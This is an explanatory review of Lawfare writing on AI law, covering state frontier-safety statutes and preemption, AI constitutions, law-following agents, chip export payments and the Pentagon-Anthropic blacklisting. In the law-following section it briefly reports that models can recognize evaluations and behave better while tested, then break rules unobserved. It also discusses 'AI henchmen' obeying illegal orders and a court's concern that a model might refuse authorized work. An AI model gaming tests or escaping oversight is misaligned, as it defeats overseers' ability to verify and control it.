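Bullock found that Congress had always overridden state law gradually. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating fares, routes and services but left in place their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. A few years after the first flight, nobody could have said who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not exist. He concluded that Congress should override narrow kinds of state law, for perhaps two years at a time, and only after deciding what federal policy should replace them.

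Bullock's history is persuasive about the moratorium, which was both very broad and empty. It is less reassuring about whether regulators can act quickly enough on AI, because they had decades to sort out electricity, and Bullock noted that three years before he wrote, ChatGPT had not been released.

### What the states passed

Meanwhile, California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Tran (2025) wrote for Lawfare in *Governing Frontier AI* that the law could be a blueprint for a national framework.

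New York's RAISE Act, which originated with Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, came next. Frazier and Thierer had criticized an early draft for requiring annual outside inspections, and predicted that developers would soon need different auditors in different states. The final act was much closer to California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it "harmonizes directly" with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Illinois then added independent audits to a similar law.

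| Measure | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Assurances that large models cannot cause catastrophes | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Hochul signed the final version in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) |
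| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

So state laws on frontier safety mostly don't form a patchwork. State laws vary more on algorithmic discrimination and children's use of chatbots, but many of these concern particular uses of AI, which Ball and Rozenshtein were willing to leave to the states. Their democratic objection still stands, because when New York and Illinois copy California's wording, California comes close to setting a national standard, as they had warned.

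### The federal response

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also assigned a task force to challenge state laws in court. One possible ground is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. LawAI predicted that the main state laws on frontier AI would probably survive such a challenge, since they treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

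An executive order can't preempt state law the way a statute can, and Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create federal versions of the states' transparency duties and a system of licensed auditors. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

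Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed passing it as written. He liked that it let the Commerce Department set minimum standards. Under SB 53, by contrast, Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a document that describes its precautions only in general terms. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expected auditors to compete for business by being lenient.

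Bullock objected to the preemption clause. "Development" in the draft includes training and fine-tuning, and courts tend to consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law prohibited. A child safety law for chatbots might likewise be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models. He would have accepted a direct trade in which Congress replaced the three state frontier laws with a stronger federal one and left other state laws alone.

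This is the most useful of Lawfare's articles on preemption because the author judges actual wording and says what change would persuade them. The author also acknowledges a large uncertainty, since the framework would depend on a Commerce Department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety.

### The companies' own constitutions

Developers also make rules for their models. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) complained that a few employees write AI constitutions in private and that no outsider enforces them. He announced a working group to study how the public could take part. Two months earlier, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) had suggested a People's AI Constitution Council.

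A week after the research agenda, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argued in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the government should not simply write AI constitutions itself. They begin by explaining that a developer can use a constitution to generate training examples, guide a model's reasoning and score its answers, so changing one sentence can affect everything a later model learns. A constitution is also in plain English, so a legislator's staff could edit it without technical help, and they therefore expect politicians to try to change it.

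They argue that the First Amendment would block many of these attempts:

1. Identifiable people write the document and a company publishes it as a statement of its values. That makes it easier to find a human speaker than in a social media feed arranged by software.
2. The companies make different moral choices. OpenAI's Model Spec allowed some white lies, for example, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude almost always forbade them.
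3. A law requiring every constitution to reject "wokeness" would regulate speech because of its content. Courts uphold such laws only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.
4. The law would also make a company publish the government's words as its own. The Supreme Court rejected something similar in 1974, when Florida tried to make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized.

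The government's best answer is that a constitution is part of a product. Courts give computer code less protection when a law targets what the code does. McMullan and Frazier accept this argument for practical passages, such as those on medical advice, but not for passages on honesty. That distinction looks hard to maintain, because a developer includes the passages on honesty to make the model honest.

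A legislature could also ignore the model's constitution and regulate what the model does. McMullan and Frazier think rules on conduct, such as a duty for AI agents to carry out contracts in good faith, would usually survive. Rules on what a chatbot may say are harder to defend. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody communicates through them, while Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson lean toward the view that they are protected. In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, the judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. If other courts agree, the government could regulate many of a model's values through its outputs, and protecting the model's constitution would matter much less.

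McMullan and Frazier would still let the government refuse to buy models whose values it dislikes, forbid models from helping with crimes, and make developers publish their constitutions. They are also open to a short mandatory core for these constitutions, covering matters such as mass destruction, that each company could add to.

Frazier has not yet reconciled his proposals. If a public council had legal power to rewrite Claude's constitution, it would face much the same First Amendment objection as Congress. Without that power, it would depend on Anthropic's consent. In his research agenda, Frazier asks what could give any process authority over a private developer, but he doesn't answer.

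### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for building obedience to the law into the model itself. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law for whoever controls them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering Navy commandos to kill a political rival. Human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI agent. Immunity rules also often protect the government from lawsuits.

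Their proposal has four steps:

1. Congress or the courts would recognize AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. At present the law places duties on persons, so an AI agent has no law to break, any more than a cow does.
2. Lawmakers would choose a core set of laws for agents to obey, including constitutional and criminal law.
3. Developers would train agents to refuse orders that break those laws.
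4. Congress would fund government agents only if the agency first showed, through a specified test, that they obeyed.

The authors feel strongly only about agents with coercive government powers, such as surveillance and prosecution. They take no firm position on private ones.

The first step has drawn two objections. At a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, some participants feared that "legal actor" status would deflect attention from developers, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. Others thought that an AI system could not fairly face legal duties without some rights, such as a right to counsel. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, replied that the law already has actors that are not legal persons, such as Spanish investment funds, which courts can fine in their own name. But a fund has money and managers who care about losing it, whereas a fine would have no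 effect on an AI agent unless somebody had set money aside for it.

The government proposal may not need the new status. Congress could instead list the acts an AI agent must refuse and place the duty on the agency that uses it.

Testing is a much harder problem and Hernandez Delgado's main criticism. Experiments have shown that models can recognize an evaluation and behave better during it, so an agent could pass the government's test and break the law later, when nobody was watching. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the danger but have no solution. The law may be a clearer and more legitimate standard than a company's moral views, as they hoped, but that does not ensure that a model will follow it. They also leave open whether the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch would conflict with such a mandate. If an agent had to accept the administration's reading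 of the law, it might obey the orders it was supposed to refuse.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe wrote the next proposal with Frazier, who usually takes the opposite side in the debate over regulation. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they note that much compliance work consists of gathering information and writing reports. As AI takes over that work, they argue, the same rule will cost companies less.

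They suggest passing safety laws now that take effect only once compliance is cheap. Supporters of regulation would accept a delay, and opponents would commit themselves in advance. In the authors' example, a law would restrict exports of models with certain dangerous capabilities. It would begin a month after the secretary of commerce found that an automated tool could do the following:

- decide whether the law covers a given model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each
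- give a clear summary for a human to review
- cost no more than $10,000 per check and be available to every company on fair terms.

The price limit would protect small companies, which was one of Frazier's main concerns about state laws. The authors also suggest that proper use of such a tool should count as evidence that a company has complied, unless a regulator can show otherwise.

They admit that AI may not make every rule cheaper to comply with. Human testers still look for dangerous behavior, and software can't shorten a required three-month wait before a release. They also concede that a secretary hostile to regulation could delay the finding.

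A more serious weakness is that the danger may arrive before the tool does. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the two to advance roughly together, at least for risks that grow with general ability. Three months after their article, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and by June the government was improvising restrictions on a related model. An official finding about error rates could easily take longer than that. Having the law take effect by a fixed date, with or without a tool, would reduce the risk but bring back some of the cost the proposal was meant to avoid.

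Companies might also learn to satisfy the tool instead of the law, an objection that came up when O'Keefe and Frazier discussed the paper on the Scaling Laws podcast. Suppose a developer checks 100 slightly different versions of a restricted model, at a total cost of $1 million. If the tool wrongly clears 1% of restricted models and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of clearing at least one version. Regulators could limit repeat checks, but they would then need people to decide when two versions count as the same model.

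## What has Lawfare published on chip exports and AI in national security?

Lawfare has published articles accusing the Trump administration of exceeding its legal powers in two disputes over AI and national security. In one, the administration demanded money from Nvidia and AMD in return for letting them sell AI chips to China. In the other, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Two courts have since reached opposite results on the blacklisting, under different statutes.

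### The Nvidia and AMD deal

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed under the limits. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* called this response entirely predictable. The Biden administration debated banning the H20 but left office without doing so. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip, and implied that it would not get one. By August the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, and AMD its MI308, if they paid the government 15 percent of the revenue, down from the 20 percent Trump said he had first requested.

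That month Rozenshtein discussed the deal on an episode of Scaling Laws with Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in Biden's White House.

Harrell started with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind American export controls. It forbids the Commerce Department from charging a fee in connection with an export license application. He thought a 15 percent payment would break that rule if it was a condition of the license, but he warned that nobody outside the deal had seen its terms.

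The other objection comes from the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government can still charge fees to recover its costs, such as the roughly $4,000 a year that arms exporters pay the State Department to register. A share of sales is much harder to describe as cost recovery. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down even a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* notes.

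Harrell also described the defense he would expect from the government. A factory in Taiwan makes the H20, so the chip never leaves an American state. Nvidia sends only a design abroad, which may not count as an "article". He thought a challenger should win anyway.

It was less clear who would sue. Nvidia had agreed to the deal because 85 percent of its Chinese revenue was better than none, and other companies would struggle to show that the payment had harmed them. Harrell had told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that exporters would eventually sue if such fees became routine. He also feared that agencies would approve dangerous sales to get the money.

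### From 15 to 25 percent

In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, and raised the government's share to 25 percent. A proclamation on 14 January 2026 changed how the government would collect it. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explained the new route for Lawfare:

1. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them.
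2. The government charges a 25 percent import duty when they arrive.
3. The chips go on to China under an export license.

The proclamation exempts chips for practically every domestic use, so in practice only those bound for China incur the duty.

This helps the government answer one objection, because it can now call the payment an import duty, which it says a 1962 trade law allows, instead of a licensing fee. But it hurts the government on the other objection, because the chips now leave for China from American soil and the argument about Taiwan no longer works. Dong replies that courts look at what a tax does, whatever its name. These chips would never enter the country if the government didn't require the detour. She adds that only Congress can create a new tax. Her case looks strong on both points, although a court might hesitate to second-guess a president who invokes national security.

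Dong is more optimistic than Harrell about finding someone who could sue. Her candidates include American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with Chinese ones, and buyers who may wait longer for scarce chips. She also suggests states that tax Nvidia's profits. If a $1 billion payment came out of those profits, a state with a 9 percent tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $9 million.

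A cloud company that sues gains only if the licenses disappear along with the payment, whereas a state needs the sales to continue without the payment. Dong says the licenses would disappear, because Trump's remarks suggest he granted them for the money. If Dong is right about Trump's motives, a state that won its case might end up with less tax revenue than before.

According to the law firm Covington (2026), as of April the Commerce Department reviewed applications to send H200s and AMD's MI325X to China more favorably than before, provided that the exporter met conditions such as the American laboratory test. Its default was still to refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

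### Does selling the chips harm American security?

Harrell thought Trump had accepted two arguments for selling the chips: that they were old, and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology than to push them toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025). Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) also doubted that the chips would help Chinese AI much, but was mainly concerned that the administration would use export licenses as leverage over private companies.

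Egan disagreed about the chips. Nvidia had reduced the H20's processing speed, which matters most for training a model, but given it a lot of fast memory, which helps in running one. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing while they work out an answer, so chips that run models well have become more valuable. Chinese developers could also use the H20 to produce training data for their next models. Egan said China could not make an equivalent, partly because other controls kept it from importing the memory.

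Winter-Levy thought a shortage of chips was probably the biggest obstacle to China's AI ambitions. By the administration's own estimate, Huawei could make about 200,000 chips a year, while Nvidia made millions. He also gave the critics' reply to the argument about dependence: China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry and would not slow down even if it could buy more from Nvidia. Egan also worried that two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, which had restricted their own sales to China at some cost, might ask why they should continue if Washington was taking a share of the proceeds.

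None of the guests defended the deal, so listeners heard the case for it only from people who doubted it. But Harrell pointed out that if selling the H20 is dangerous, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it safer. The government could instead have demanded a weaker chip or checks on the buyers.

The sum was also not large by federal budget standards. Winter-Levy put it at about $600 million, though 15 percent of the roughly $15 billion in lost sales he mentioned would be $2.25 billion. Egan suggested letting Chinese companies rent chips in data centers that American companies control, which would earn money and let Washington cut off access later.

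It is harder to argue that the H200 is obsolete. According to Dong, the H200 and the similar H100 were Nvidia's best-selling AI chips worldwide until its current generation arrived.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of the other dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

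That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare on its own, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

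On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

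The government threatened or used three statutes:

| Statute | Relevant power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compelling companies to supply what national defense requires | Hegseth threatened to use it, then chose the designation |
| Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Excluding a risky supplier from sensitive defense systems, without telling it first | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026 |
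| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluding a risky supplier, ordinarily after 30 days' notice | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in September 2026; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### Lawfare's predictions and the courts

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, was cautious about the first of these. He thought the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded and that ambiguities in the law helped both sides.

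He was far more confident a few days later. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the government's position close to untenable. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. They read that as covert hostile action, such as a hidden backdoor, whereas Anthropic's limits were in a contract the Pentagon had signed. They conceded that a supplier able to restrict its product during a military operation creates a real reliability problem, but said the Pentagon could have solved it by buying from someone else.

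They also thought the government had contradicted itself. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation because its technology was essential, then declared the company a danger, then planned to keep using Claude for another six months. The ban on commercial activity went furthest beyond the statute. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply the computing power Anthropic needs to operate.

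Judge Lin agreed with most of this. She temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the August ruling, the government's lawyers had backed away from the memorandum's central claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

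Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, criticized the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

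A month later the Pentagon won the parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work.

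The judges considered different statutes, but they also seem to have viewed the danger differently. Lin gave weight to the fact that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has it, while Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic might build into the model beforehand. His concern is understandable, since Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution it wrote, but it applies to any developer that shapes its model's values. Lin also found no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and the government was even discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos.

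Endrias and Rozenshtein were right about one designation and, so far, wrong about the other. They had assumed that Hegseth was using only section 3252, because the 2018 act seemed to require notice that Anthropic never received, but the Pentagon invoked both laws. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the majority accepted urgent national security grounds for excluding the company immediately.

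Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Frazier supported Anthropic's reading of the law in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026), objecting that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Such rehearings are rare, so three cases are weak evidence for that forecast.

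Rozenshtein has also taken Anthropic's side in court. Eleven days after the March article, he filed a brief in support of the company in the D.C. Circuit. Lawfare now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from his university. The biography published with the March article mentions no such tie. Lin agreed with much of his analysis, which suggests that it was sound on section 3252. His later work on the dispute would need a prominent disclosure.

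### Who watches an AI system that is secret?

Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits itself even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so enforcement would have depended on people inside the government.

Ashley Deeks, a Lawfare contributing editor, calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box" because even experts often can't explain how a system reached its answer, and official secrecy hides the system from nearly everyone who might ask. In Lawfare in 2023, she suggested that Congress borrow from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve operations in writing and report them to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar rule for the riskiest uses of AI would make a senior official take responsibility and give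 some legislators a chance to object.

Her model suits a single large decision, such as whether to field a weapon that chooses its own targets, better than it suits many analysts' daily use of a general-purpose AI model. Most military use of Claude is of the second kind. Endrias and Rozenshtein list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations as uses, and cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that American strikes in Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump's ban.

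A ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover such battlefield uses, because a person still gives the order. But a commander who has minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust the model's analysis, and a mistake in it could kill the wrong people. The public can't judge how often that happens, or how much Claude contributed to the strikes in Iran, without information the Pentagon keeps secret.

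### Terrorist groups

Lawfare's older interest in counterterrorism has also led it to cover AI. In September 2026 its foreign policy editor, Daniel Byman, interviewed Tricia Bacon of American University and Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy for *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Juelich 2026). They discussed how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and others are using AI to become deadlier, the problems these groups have with the technology, and how governments use AI against them.

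Catastrophic AI-enabled terrorism came up as a risk, but assessing it requires different evidence than the groups' present activities provide. Knowing that a group uses AI does not show how much more harm AI enables it to do. Researchers would need to know what its members could have done with ordinary search engines, manuals and experienced recruits, which is hard to study in groups that hide from the police.
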